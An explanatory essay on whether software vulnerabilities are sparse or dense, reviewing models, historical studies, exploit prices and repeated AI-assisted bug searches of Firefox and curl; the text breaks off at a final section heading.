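# Are software vulnerabilities sparse or dense, and whom does AI bug-finding help?

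## The sparse-or-dense question and its logic

A software vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to break a program's security. Large programs contain undiscovered vulnerabilities, and the value of looking for them depends on how many there are. If vulnerabilities are sparse, each one that a defender finds and fixes noticeably reduces what attackers can use. If they are dense, fixing one more makes no noticeable difference, because attackers have thousands of others to choose from. For a long time the question was hard to test because finding vulnerabilities took skilled people a lot of work, but AI systems now find them by the hundred.

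In *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, his keynote to the Black Hat conference on 6 August 2014, the security researcher Dan Geer asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. He credited the question to an article that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier had published in The Atlantic that May. Geer said that removing one vulnerability from six is a 15% improvement (a sixth is nearer 17%), while removing one from six thousand has "no detectable value".

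Schneier (2014), in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, considered the narrower question of whether the National Security Agency should report the vulnerabilities it finds or keep them for attacks. He reasoned that if vulnerabilities are "plentiful" rather than "sparse", the ones the Americans find and the ones the Chinese find will mostly differ, so fixing the ones the Americans find will hardly hinder anybody else. He thought vulnerabilities probably were plentiful, but he still wanted the government to fix almost all of those it found, because some are much easier to find than others, and when one person finds a flaw, another is likely to find it soon. Heartbleed, a hole in a widely used encryption library, went unnoticed for two years until two researchers found it independently within two days of each other.

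Geer based a larger policy proposal on the question, one that Schneier's article already mentions. He argued that the US government should openly corner the world market in vulnerabilities by offering ten times any competing bid, and should publish everything it buys. The high prices would draw more people into the work, and publication would make rivals' stockpiles worthless. Some sellers would refuse to deal with Americans, but they would know that someone with automated tools might find the same flaw and sell it first.

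The plan depends on how many vulnerabilities there are. If they are sparse "or even merely numerous", the buyer eventually wins. If they are dense, the purchases only raise costs for the taxpayers who fund them and for the software makers, who must repair an endless supply of flaws. Geer believed that vulnerabilities were "scarce enough for this to work", but he gave no measurement. Colleagues had told him of web applications larger than two gigabytes, with 20,000 variables, that only a machine could have written, along with the vulnerabilities in them. He said machine-made vulnerabilities might change his analysis, but he could not yet tell in which direction.

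Geer's concern was that if vulnerabilities were dense, money spent finding them would be wasted. Later, more attention went to the fear that a flood of discoveries might help attackers by showing them where to strike before users install the fixes. That fear needs a separate argument, because slow patching can cause this harm whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense.

### Existing, reachable and found

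Arguments about density often confuse three quantities: the number of vulnerabilities in a program, the number that a given method can reach, and the share that attackers and defenders have each found. Fuzzing, which automatically feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs to make it fail, is good at provoking crashes but poor at detecting other failures, such as a program showing one customer another customer's records. In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Jonathan Spring (2023) imagines a fuzzer that runs for 300 hours and finds nothing. That result could mean that the program has no flaws or that its flaws lie where the fuzzer cannot reach them.

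Some writers on AI security also use "sparse" and "dense" to describe the search for vulnerabilities. Sampling is sparse when attackers and defenders each examine a little of the code, and dense when they examine nearly all of it. This can be confusing because the two senses tend to be inversely related. Vulnerabilities can look dense for decades because few people have searched for them, and a dense search followed by repairs might make them sparse.

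### Stock and inflow

Programs also change while people search them. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models undiscovered vulnerabilities as a pool that new code, updates and configuration changes keep refilling. Let U be the number in the pool. Leaving aside the flaws that vanish unnoticed when a company rewrites or retires old code, the pool changes over time as

dU/dt = inflow − discovery, where discovery = rate × U.

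Suppose that new code adds 50 vulnerabilities a year and that searchers find roughly a tenth of the undiscovered stock, U, each year. The stock stops changing at U = 500, when 0.1 × U equals 50. Searchers then find 50 vulnerabilities a year, and vulnerabilities go undiscovered for ten years on average.

Suppose a better tool raises the rate to 1. Discoveries immediately jump from 50 a year to a pace of 500 a year, then slow as the stock shrinks. They settle at the original 50 a year, with a stock of 50. Attackers then have a tenth as many unknown flaws to look for, and the average flaw lasts one year instead of ten. Faghani describes the same two phases as a "transient discovery shock" and a persistent floor that depends on how fast new vulnerabilities arrive.

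We can learn very little from the jump alone about whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. A program with 500,000 undiscovered vulnerabilities and the same inflow would also yield 500 at first if the new tool found only one in a thousand each year.

| Time since the new tool arrived | Finds per year, starting stock of 500 | Finds per year, starting stock of 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 500 | 500 |
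| 1 year | 216 | 500 |
| 3 years | 72 | 499 |
| 5 years | 53 | 498 |

Those who think vulnerabilities are sparse and those who think they are dense should both expect the surge. They disagree about the later rows, so the evidence to look for is whether yields fall.

Even a steady yield of vulnerabilities is hard to interpret. Schneier (2015), in *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?*, linked to a follow-up column in which Geer proposed watching the patches for a large body of code. If they kept up a "relatively constant hum", he suggested, the flaws might be too dense to diminish. One of Schneier's readers objected that Geer had ignored the rate at which developers introduce vulnerabilities, and the model supports this objection. Once the stock of flaws has settled, the rate of discovery equals the rate at which developers add new ones. If they add 50 a year, searchers report 50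 a year whether the stock is 500 or 50. To learn about the stock, researchers have to separate flaws in old, unchanged code from flaws that arrived with recent changes.

Inflow can also change. If machine-written code, which worries Geer, doubled it to 100 a year, the floor would double too, however good the search. Murphy and Stone (2025) note in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that bug fixes and security rewrites can also add to the inflow by introducing new vulnerabilities.

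Better tools create a different problem, since each may find flaws that the previous one could not. Suppose that three years after the surge, when finds have fallen to 72 a year, a new tool exposes another 430 vulnerabilities and the pace returns to about 500 a year. An observer who counted only the total would see repeated high yields and conclude that the supply was inexhaustible, even though the first tool had found nearly all the vulnerabilities it could. A fair test reruns the same tool on the same code after the repairs. A stronger tool can then be run, with its finds counted separately.

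### When attackers and defenders both search

The pool model has a single group of searchers and does not distinguish attackers from defenders. An attacker most wants zero-days, vulnerabilities that the software's maker does not know of or has not yet fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) worked out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* how many zero-days an attacker can expect to gain as both sides search harder.

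Take a program with N vulnerabilities, and let the attacker and the defender each find a share x of them, independently. The attacker finds N·x. The defender has found the same share x of that haul, and those flaws are of no further use as zero-days. The attacker alone therefore holds

N·x·(1 − x).

With N = 1,000, the attacker alone holds 90 vulnerabilities when each side finds a tenth of them, 250 when each finds half, and about 10 when each finds 99%. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker until each has found half, and then helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. While both sides have found little, almost everything the attacker finds is new to the defender. Once the defender has found nearly everything, the attacker can hold few vulnerabilities alone.

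The same arithmetic shows when Schneier's argument about American and Chinese discoveries is correct. If two countries each find 100 out of 1,000 vulnerabilities, they will have about 10 in common. If there are 100,000 to find, the expected overlap is 0.1, so a country that fixed all 100 of its discoveries would barely reduce the other's collection. The value of a fix against a given attacker is proportional to the chance that the attacker has found the flaw or soon will. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, that chance is lower when vulnerabilities are dense, but a stronger attacker raises it.

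The assumption that attackers and defenders search with equal effort is often false. If the attacker finds a share a of the N vulnerabilities and the defender finds a share d, the attacker is left with N·a·(1 − d). Out of 1,000 vulnerabilities, an attacker who finds half against a defender who finds a tenth keeps 450; with the shares reversed, the attacker keeps 50. A defender who does not search never reaches the favourable end of the curve, and Murphy and Stone see this as the weak point in applying the theory. They accept that a fixed system has a finite number of vulnerabilities and that defenders could plausibly find them all with enough investment. But many companies invest little in security, run old software and install fixes slowly, so what defenders could achieve with enough effort does little to protect those companies' customers.

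Whether the two sides search independently matters just as much. Suppose each side finds half of the 1,000. If they use the same tool in the same way and find the same 500, the attacker has no zero-days. If the attacker deliberately searches where the defender's tools don't, and their finds never overlap, the attacker has 500. If they search independently, the attacker has about 250. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that highly optimised automated tools might produce more correlated discoveries than people do, which would favour the defender and could offset the attacker's early advantage from more searching. For this reason, they called the short-run effect of automation ambiguous.

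The overlap between searches can also be used to estimate the total number of vulnerabilities. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching two samples and counting how many fish appear in both. Similarly, if two independent searches each find 100 vulnerabilities and 10 are shared, the estimated total is 100 × 100 / 10 = 1,000. Geer proposed a similar method for software in a follow-up column, using three or more independent tests of the same target. Spring doubts that the method suits fuzzing, because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability and because the searches are not statistically independent. The second problem also matters for AI searches, since similar models may find the same vulnerabilities because they search in similar ways, and the formula would then underestimate how many remain.

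Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model also assumes that no new vulnerabilities arrive during the search and that a flaw becomes harmless as soon as a defender discovers it. In practice, users take time to install fixes, and their machines remain vulnerable until they do. Developers also add new vulnerabilities as they write code. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore say that defenders gain the long-run advantage only if they find a large majority of the vulnerabilities in their systems and find them faster than developers add new ones.

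### Proofs that vulnerabilities are unlimited

All of this assumes that the number of vulnerabilities is finite. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) dispute that in *Vulnerability Abundance* with a 622-line C program called the Vulnerability Factory. The program starts with eleven deliberate flaws, each of a different class. Each time it runs, it reads a counter n, writes the source code of a new module containing five more flaws, compiles and loads the module, and raises the counter by one. The flaws vary with the counter. For example, one is a memory buffer of size 16 + n that an attacker can overflow, so a method that works against one module must be changed to work against the next. After k runs there are 11 + 5k flaws, a total that grows without limit. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos argue that every flaw would qualify for its own entry in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known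 vulnerabilities, because each module is a separate component that could be repaired on its own.

Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos anticipate the complaint that they have merely built a machine for making vulnerabilities, and reply that a count does not depend on where the counted things came from. They are right about the count, but this does not settle whether fixing vulnerabilities helps. The supply is endless only because each run of the machine adds five new pieces of bad code, and with them five new flaws. At any moment the number of flaws is finite, and a programmer could stop it growing by deleting the code generator. The two write that their result "resolves the dense-versus-sparse debate". But the debate is about whether people can find and patch every vulnerability in a particular well-engineered program, and they concede that this may be possible.

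Spring argues from the theory of computation instead. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop (the halting problem). Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial question about what programs do. Spring supposes that a function could label each state of any program as secure or vulnerable. That function would have to determine how long the list of states is, and hence whether the program ever stops. No such function can exist, so there is no general method for listing a program's vulnerabilities.

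Undecidability rules out a single method that works on all programs. It leaves open whether people can find all the flaws in a particular program, and Spring himself points to specialised tools that prove specific properties of specific systems. Undecidability may also mean that nobody can certify a program as free of vulnerabilities, but people can still find and remove the last one.

Spring acknowledges that real computers are finite and offers a second argument for them. A program that uses 3.5 gigabytes of memory has about 10 to the power of 8.4 billion possible states, and even 10 to the power of 77 is too many to check one at a time. The figure is correct, but it counts states, and a single vulnerability can cover an astronomical number of them. Adding one missing length check may make all of those states unreachable. Spring grants that an isolated machine with four gigabytes does not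 have infinitely many vulnerabilities in the technical sense, but replies that a network connection gives the program unlimited input. But unlimited input does not make the program longer. If all the failures that one repair would fix count as one vulnerability, as Spring proposes, then a program with a fixed text has a finite number of places that can need repair. Neither proof therefore refutes a claim like Mozilla's that the defects in its Firefox browser are finite.

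Spring's conclusion also doesn't settle Geer's question, because by "dense" Spring means that there will always be another vulnerability. In the earlier example, the stock settles at 50 as new code adds vulnerabilities, so there is always another to find, yet each repair removes 2% of those that remain. Vulnerabilities can therefore keep appearing indefinitely and still be sparse at any given time. Spring comes closer to Geer's concern when he asks, without answering, whether defenders can make the next vulnerability cost an attacker more to find than it is worth. The answer depends on how quickly finds become rarer in real software, which can't be derived from a theorem about programs in general.

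## Evidence from before AI bug-finding

### Discovery over time

If repairs use up the supply of vulnerabilities, people should report fewer of them in the same code as it gets older. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), looked for that decline in ICAT, a US government index of published vulnerabilities. He dated each vulnerability by the release of the oldest version listed as affected, and had 1,391 to study after cleaning the records.

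He first followed four operating-system releases: Windows NT 4.0, with 111 flaws, Solaris 2.5.1 with 106, Red Hat Linux 7.0 with 51 and FreeBSD 4.0 with 39. Fitting trend lines to the reports revealed no significant decline in any of them. He then grouped the flaws by the year in which they entered the code, and of the years 1997 to 2000 only 1999 showed a clear decline. Pooling all the flaws did produce a downward curve, but Rescorla warned that this exaggerated the effect, because programs released late in the study could not yet contain old flaws. Even the pooled curve implies a half-life of about 2.8 years. (His text gives 2.5 years in one place and three and a half in another.)

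Rescorla went on to doubt that finding flaws pays. Suppose a researcher discovers a flaw that nobody else knows. Publishing it along with a fix leads to attacks on people who are slow to install the fix, at a cost C_pub. Staying silent costs nothing unless an attacker also finds the flaw, which happens with probability p. In that case secret attacks come first, at a cost C_priv, and the public ones follow once the secret is out. Publishing reduces the expected harm only if

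p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If p is 10%, publishing does net good only if the secret attacks do more than nine times as much damage as the public ones. If the supply of flaws is effectively endless, p is close to zero and publishing does net harm. Rescorla suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to patching and recovery, although he thought research into automatic discovery might well be worthwhile.

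Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), got a different result for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security. They followed fifteen releases over seven and a half years, starting with version 2.3 in May 1998, and searched old source code by hand to find when each of 140 vulnerabilities had entered it. Eighty-seven were already in the 1998 code. Of the 86 that their trend analysis covers, people reported 58 in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. The decline was slow, and half of the reported flaws in the 1998 code took at least 2.6 years to find.

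Part of the disagreement comes from how many years the data covered. OpenBSD's decline became statistically significant only after six years. Rescorla had about three years of data for FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat 7.0, probably too little to detect such a slow change, but nearly seven years for Windows NT and Solaris. One of his tests showed a significant decline at the end of each series, but he discounted it because his records left out flaws not yet found.

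The quality of the records also differed. ICAT often listed only recent versions as affected, which made old flaws look new, whereas Ozment and Schechter dated flaws from the code. ICAT's errors probably added noise to Rescorla's results, but he argued that they would make depletion look faster, so they do not easily explain why he found so little depletion.

OpenBSD may have been unusual. Ozment and Schechter chose it because a failure to find depletion there would have suggested that less careful projects had none either. They did find depletion, which shows that it can happen but is weak evidence about Windows. Rescorla's result is also weaker than it first sounds, because he could not rule out a constant rate of discovery but did not show that the rate was constant.

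Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, suggested treating the OpenBSD study as what ecologists call removal-capture. If two equal hunts each catch the same fraction of the animals present, and none are released, the original population can be estimated from how much smaller the second catch is. With catches of 58 and 28 flaws, the estimate is 58² / (58 − 28), or about 112 flaws, of which about 26 remained. Ozment and Schechter's own statistical model estimated that 67.6% had already been reported, which implies about 42 remaining. Either figure would mean that vulnerabilities were sparse in the original ten million lines of OpenBSD, at least for the search methods of the time. Both figures are fragile, however. Ozment declined to fit such a model in his later dissertation because the discoveries were not independent.

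These studies could not measure how hard people were searching, which can affect how many vulnerabilities they find. After Heartbleed drew attention to OpenSSL, the encryption library that contained it, the project's developers became far more active, and by the end of 2016 they had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) concludes that a low count of known vulnerabilities may only mean that a project puts little effort into looking for them. A falling count could likewise mean that searchers have lost interest.

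Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. The number of known flaws per line of code fell over time in both projects, but in newly written code it fluctuated without clear improvement. The gains therefore seem to have come from repairing old code rather than from writing better code. The most recent releases look safer than they are because some of their flaws have not been found yet. The pattern may not be general. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* reports strong rises in some projects, strong falls in others and no overall trend.

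### Rediscovery

Rescorla's argument depends on how often attackers find the same flaws as defenders. In June 2004 a member of a cryptography mailing list objected that, in his experience, others were likely to find the bugs he found. Rescorla replied that the question needed more study.

Overlapping discoveries also allow the fish-counting estimate described earlier, which ecologists call capture–recapture. If two searchers find n1 and n2 flaws and share m, the total is about n1 × n2 / m, provided that every flaw is equally easy to find and the searches are independent. If two teams find 100 flaws each, the estimate is 1,000 when they share 10 and 200 when they share 50. Small overlaps make the estimate unstable. In Geer's example, a biologist bands 41 frogs, later catches 62, and finds bands on six of them, which implies 424 frogs. A seventh banded frog would have lowered the estimate to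 363.

A worse problem is that some flaws are easier to find than others. If a program has 100 easy flaws, of which each searcher finds half, and 900 hard ones, of which each finds 5%, then each searcher finds 95 flaws, and they share about 27, mostly easy ones. The formula gives about 330 flaws instead of 1,000. Geer describes a remedy from research on design reviews, which is to sort the flaws by difficulty and estimate each group separately. In this example it gives the right total, but the hard group's estimate depends on an expected overlap of only two or three flaws. Searchers who look in the same places bias the estimate downwards in the same way. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that publishing a flaw draws other people to the code around it, so reporting flaws can also distort the estimate.

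Two 2017 studies measured how often vulnerabilities are rediscovered. For one of them, the RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits dating from 2002 to 2016. They estimated that an exploit and its vulnerability survived for an average of 6.9 years after discovery. A quarter lasted no more than 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. Within a year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in a given stockpile.

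In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris used public bug trackers, credits in security advisories and records that Google supplied to count how many serious vulnerabilities at least two separate parties had reported.

| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | With a second finder | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
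| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures come from the October 2017 revision. In the original July version, Herr and colleagues also combined their rates with an estimate of the National Security Agency's holdings. They suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. After feedback from reviewers, they rechecked the data and found that they had misread Chrome's "duplicate" label. Some duplicates were repeat reports from one person, and others came from Google's own automated fuzzing system. Corrections and newly accessible records lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points each, and the researchers dropped the NSA calculation.

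Even after the revision, the gap between the two studies is large. Within 90 days, RAND's rediscovery rate was below 1%, while Chrome's was 9.5% and Android's 20.2%. The main reason is probably that the studies looked at different kinds of flaws. RAND's collection held flaws that skilled researchers had turned into working exploits and kept secret, whereas bug trackers hold whatever people report, including flaws that common tools find easily. In data from the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, a second person found 16.9% of the most severe flaws, but 28.1% and 25.8% of those in the next two tiers, which suggests that the kind of flaw affects the rate.

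The studies also defined a second finder differently. Herr and colleagues counted any two independent parties, such as Google's fuzzer and an outsider. Ablon and Bogart counted only cases in which a privately held flaw became public. Neither method detects a second attacker who finds a flaw and says nothing, so both can miss the overlap that matters most to a government deciding whether to keep a flaw secret. Ablon noted that the ideal test would compare several private collections of flaws.

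Public records also omit other rediscoveries. People have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is out, and projects do not always record a second report. Heartbleed, the best-known case of rediscovery, is not counted among OpenSSL's two duplicates because the project's records credit only one finder.

A rediscovery rate alone is not enough to estimate how many flaws exist. If all flaws were equally easy to find, a rate of 12.7% would mean that the other searchers had found about an eighth of the pool, but the pool could hold fifty flaws or fifty thousand. The rates are evidence against Rescorla's extreme case, in which the chance of rediscovery is practically zero. But under his inequality, disclosure is worthwhile at a 12.7% rate only if secret attacks do about seven times as much damage as public ones, and at 5.7% only if they do about seventeen times as much. These rates cover roughly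 one year, however, and the longer a flaw stays unfixed, the more likely someone else is to find it.

### Code age

Google's records of memory-safety flaws in Android, its phone operating system, offer a different way to look for depletion. These flaws are mistakes in handling memory that can let an attacker corrupt a program. They are common in C and C++ code, but languages such as Rust prevent most of them. Around 2019, Google began writing more of Android's new code in safer languages but left most of the old code in place.

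Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert of Google reported in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) that memory-safety flaws had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024, so the share did not fall merely because other flaws increased. Android still contained a lot of C and C++, so changes to new code alone could not have cut the total so quickly if old code had kept yielding flaws at the same rate.

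Vander Stoep and Rebert's explanation is that flaws are concentrated in new code and become rarer as it ages. They estimated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. If the decline is exponential, the half-life is 1.7 to 2.8 years. Writing new code in memory-safe languages nearly stops the inflow of memory-safety flaws, while continued discovery and repair shrink the existing stock. A company can therefore greatly reduce these flaws without rewriting its old code.

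Vander Stoep's 2025 update, *Rust in Android*, reported that memory-safety flaws had fallen below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, which it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in its historical data for C and C++. A difference of several thousandfold is unlikely to arise just because the Rust code is newer and people have had less time to search it.

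In the OpenBSD study, Ozment and Schechter also found that reports of flaws in the original code declined over time, which is consistent with Google's claim about age. The original code made up 61% of the final version and contained 62% of the flaws reported during the study, but this doesn't contradict the claim, because those flaws accumulated over seven and a half years and people had less time to find flaws in the newer code.

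These figures include only the flaws that people found with the methods of their time. If researchers and automated tests concentrate on recent changes, old code will appear safer than it is. The decline also leaves out flaws that those methods could not detect, however many there were. An AI system that examines old code as closely as new code can test whether the old flaws were really gone.

### Prices

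If vulnerabilities were running out, each new one should take more work to find, and its price should rise. Schechter proposed an open market in vulnerability reports because the going price would approximate the labour needed to find a vulnerability. But the trade is mostly secret, and the public sees little more than the offers that some brokers advertise.

Those offers have risen steeply. The broker Zerodium advertised $1 million for a remote takeover of an iPhone in 2015, and by 2019 it offered up to $2.5 million for an Android equivalent. Lorenzo Franceschi-Bicchierai reported in TechCrunch in April 2024 that another broker, Crowdfense, was offering $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits. The highest price on its 2019 list was $3 million. In August 2025 he reported that Advanced Security Solutions, a new company in the United Arab Emirates, was offering up to $20 million for a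 way to break into any smartphone with a text message. At that price, Geer's plan to outbid every rival tenfold would cost $200 million for a single purchase.

Advertised prices can be far from what buyers pay. One firm told Ablon and Bogart that it charged three to five times the prices on Zerodium's 2016 list. On the other hand, a former executive at the defence contractor L3Harris pleaded guilty in October 2025 to selling at least eight exploit components to a Russian broker. US prosecutors said he received about $1.3 million for them.

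The largest offers are for complete, reliable attacks, which usually require several vulnerabilities. An attacker might need one flaw to run code in a messaging app, another to escape the restrictions that isolate the app, and a third to take control of the operating system. The whole chain must work on current models, preferably without the owner touching anything. If the manufacturer adds another barrier, the attacker needs another flaw and the price goes up, even if the phone has as many vulnerabilities as before. A phone could have thousands of flaws but very few that can be combined into a complete attack.

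Strong demand can raise prices too. Ablon and Bogart found that researchers took a median of 22 days to turn a vulnerability into a working exploit, so that labour is unlikely to explain a price in the millions. Governments pay for access to particular people's phones, and that access can be worth millions to them even if the exploit took little work.

Exploit prices have sometimes been high even when exploits were plentiful. When Zerodium raised its top Android price above its iPhone price in September 2019, its founder, Chaouki Bekrar, said that iPhone exploits were flooding the market. In May 2020 the company stopped buying several kinds of iPhone exploit for a few months because it had received too many, though its price list still included offers of up to $2 million for the best iPhone attacks.

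## What repeated AI searches of the same software show

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the first large public trial of automated bug-finding in 2016. In its Cyber Grand Challenge, seven computer systems attacked and patched software for hours without human help. The organisers wrote the programs for the contest and planted the flaws in them. For a second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, they planted flaws in real open-source programs. In the final in August 2025, the competing systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

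Planted flaws test how well a tool searches. They cannot measure how common flaws are in ordinary code, because the organisers decide how many to plant. They could still help estimate the number of natural flaws. If a tool finds 80% of the planted flaws and 18 natural ones, there might be 18 / 0.8, or about 22, natural flaws in all. This assumes that natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. The natural flaws in a widely used program have already survived years of testing, so they are probably harder to find, and the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

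Other AI systems were already finding flaws in software that people use. In 2024 Google reported that AI-written test code had found 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that its free fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, already tested. In August 2025 Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, reported a real one in the file-transfer program curl, according to *A new breed of analyzers* (2025) by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. A system from the company XBOW reached the top of the US rankings on HackerOne, where software makers pay for reports of flaws. The security researcher Sean Heelan ran OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on the code around a flaw that he had already found in the Linux kernel. Only eight runs found the flaw, so one failed search is weak evidence that code is clean. The model also found a new flaw in the same part of the kernel.

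To see whether AI can use up a program's flaws, someone has to search it again after its makers have fixed the first batch.

### Firefox

Mozilla has used several AI models to search its Firefox browser for security flaws. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 flaws in Firefox 148. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then found 271, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 in April 2026, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 more.

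The second search found twelve times as many flaws as the first, so the first had missed most of them. The later drop to 81 is what we would expect if fewer flaws remained. But that search used GPT-6 Cyber, a different model from a different company, and a weaker or shorter search could have produced the same drop. Running Mythos Preview again on the repaired browser, with the same effort, would show which explanation is right.

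Firefox's later security advisories are little help. Mozilla used to group the memory-safety flaws that its own staff found under a single CVE. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that it now publishes a separate advisory for each flaw, which raises the count even if the number of flaws stays the same. Since September, Mozilla has also released new versions more often, which spreads the fixes over more releases. Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, since companies do not have to assign CVEs to flaws they discover themselves.

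### curl

The best record of repeated AI searches comes from curl, which has about 176,000 lines of C code and runs in an estimated thirty billion installations. Stenberg's team works out when each vulnerability entered the code and publishes most of what it learns.

Stenberg told etn.se that before AI tools arrived, curl's developers regularly ran four established code analysers and fixed whatever those found, until all four reported nothing. A batch of AI-generated reports that arrived in September 2025 led to 50 fixes. Over the following months, AI tools led to between 200 and 300 fixes, including fixes for a dozen or more vulnerabilities.

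Mythos searched curl in May 2026 and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, writes that his team accepted only one, of low severity. He thought this natural, because earlier tools had already found the easier bugs and new ones were getting harder to find. The next release, in June, still fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for curl, which suggests that the supply was not yet depleted. AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI security audits, says the news about Mythos prompted a wave of research by others.

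| curl release, 2026 | Days since the previous release | Vulnerabilities fixed |
|---|---|---|
| March | 63 | 4 |
| April | 49 | 8 |
| June | 56 | 18 |
| September | 70 | 9 |
| October | 42 | 24 |

September's lower figure probably doesn't mean that curl is running out of flaws either. Its maintainers took July off from vulnerability reports, so some flaws found that month may have reached them only in time for the October release.

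On August 24, Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its own system and sent him 29 reports. His team accepted six of them as vulnerabilities, all of low severity (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*). Stanislav Fort works for AISLE and was advertising its product, but Stenberg had published the empty results beforehand, and curl's maintainers judged the reports. The result shows that a tool can stop finding flaws in a program while other flaws remain. It does not rank the tools, because curl had already fixed what the other two had found.

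Some of the remaining flaws were serious. On 15 September, three weeks after the empty lists, a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it. She had found it with OSS Scanner, a new Anthropic service that searches open-source projects. Many conditions have to be right for the attack to work, and a crash is more likely. Stenberg still rated the flaw high, the second most severe of his four levels. Curl had published only two vulnerabilities of that severity since 2021 (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Anthropic has apparently not said which model the service uses, so a newer model may have found what Mythos missed.

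The 14 October release that fixed it covered 24 vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 16 October 2026. AISLE said its audit found 18 of them. It had found six of the vulnerabilities fixed in June and six of those fixed in September, so its own yield was rising, although it may have improved its system or searched harder. By 24 October, Stenberg's team had confirmed another 13 vulnerabilities.

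In November, OSS Scanner sent curl 45 more vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, says his team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, and rejected the other four. The 11% confirmation rate was below the 15% to 16% Stenberg had reported for submissions in the spring. But the two rates are hard to compare because curl had since raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

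In his blog archive, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, Stenberg counts 81 curl vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026 by November. As of July 2025, curl's record for a whole year was 24, set in 2016.

### Are curl's flaws getting younger?

Stenberg (2026), in *Approaching zero bugs?*, proposed two signs that a project is running out of bugs. The number of fixes should fall, and newly reported flaws should get younger over time because the tools would already have found the old ones. In April he looked at curl's figures for both and concluded, "We are not close".

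The rate of bug fixes has not fallen since. From March to September, curl's releases averaged between four and six fixes a day, with no clear trend. In the autumn, Stenberg counted a little over 200 fixes in just over three weeks, or about nine a day.

Old flaws have kept turning up too. Stenberg's *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that in July 2025 curl's vulnerabilities had been in the code for a median of about six years and a mean of about eight when they were reported. The mean was still eight in March 2026. Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), reported that four of April's eight new vulnerabilities had been in the code for more than twenty years. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that one of the 18 vulnerabilities curl fixed in June dated from March 2001.

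These ages are weaker evidence than they look, because the average age of new finds changes slowly even when the number of remaining flaws is falling fast. In the pool model described earlier, the flaws that the better tool finds at first are ten years old on average. After a year, discovery has slowed by more than half, but the average age of new finds is still about nine and a half years, and it takes three years to fall to five. Stenberg's averages change even more slowly, because they cover every vulnerability in curl's history. AI tools have been finding large numbers of flaws in curl for little more than a year, so steady ages are compatible with either sparse or dense vulnerabilities.

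The vulnerabilities' ages also give a minimum for how many existed at once. By June 2026 people had found 206 vulnerabilities in curl, and Stenberg's *A curl mountain movie* (2026) shows that version 7.34.0, released in 2013, contained 101 of them. Fixing one would have removed at most 1% of the vulnerabilities in that version.

The severity of flaws matters more to an attacker than their number. Stenberg (2026) says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, slides for an October talk, that new findings tend to be less serious. Many require sequences of options that no real application is likely to use, and he describes the number of possible combinations as almost infinite. People may therefore keep finding minor flaws for as long as the maintainers agree to call them vulnerabilities. High-severity flaws have been rare even under far more intense searching, so serious flaws in curl may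 be sparse and minor ones dense.

### Linux and the overlap between searches

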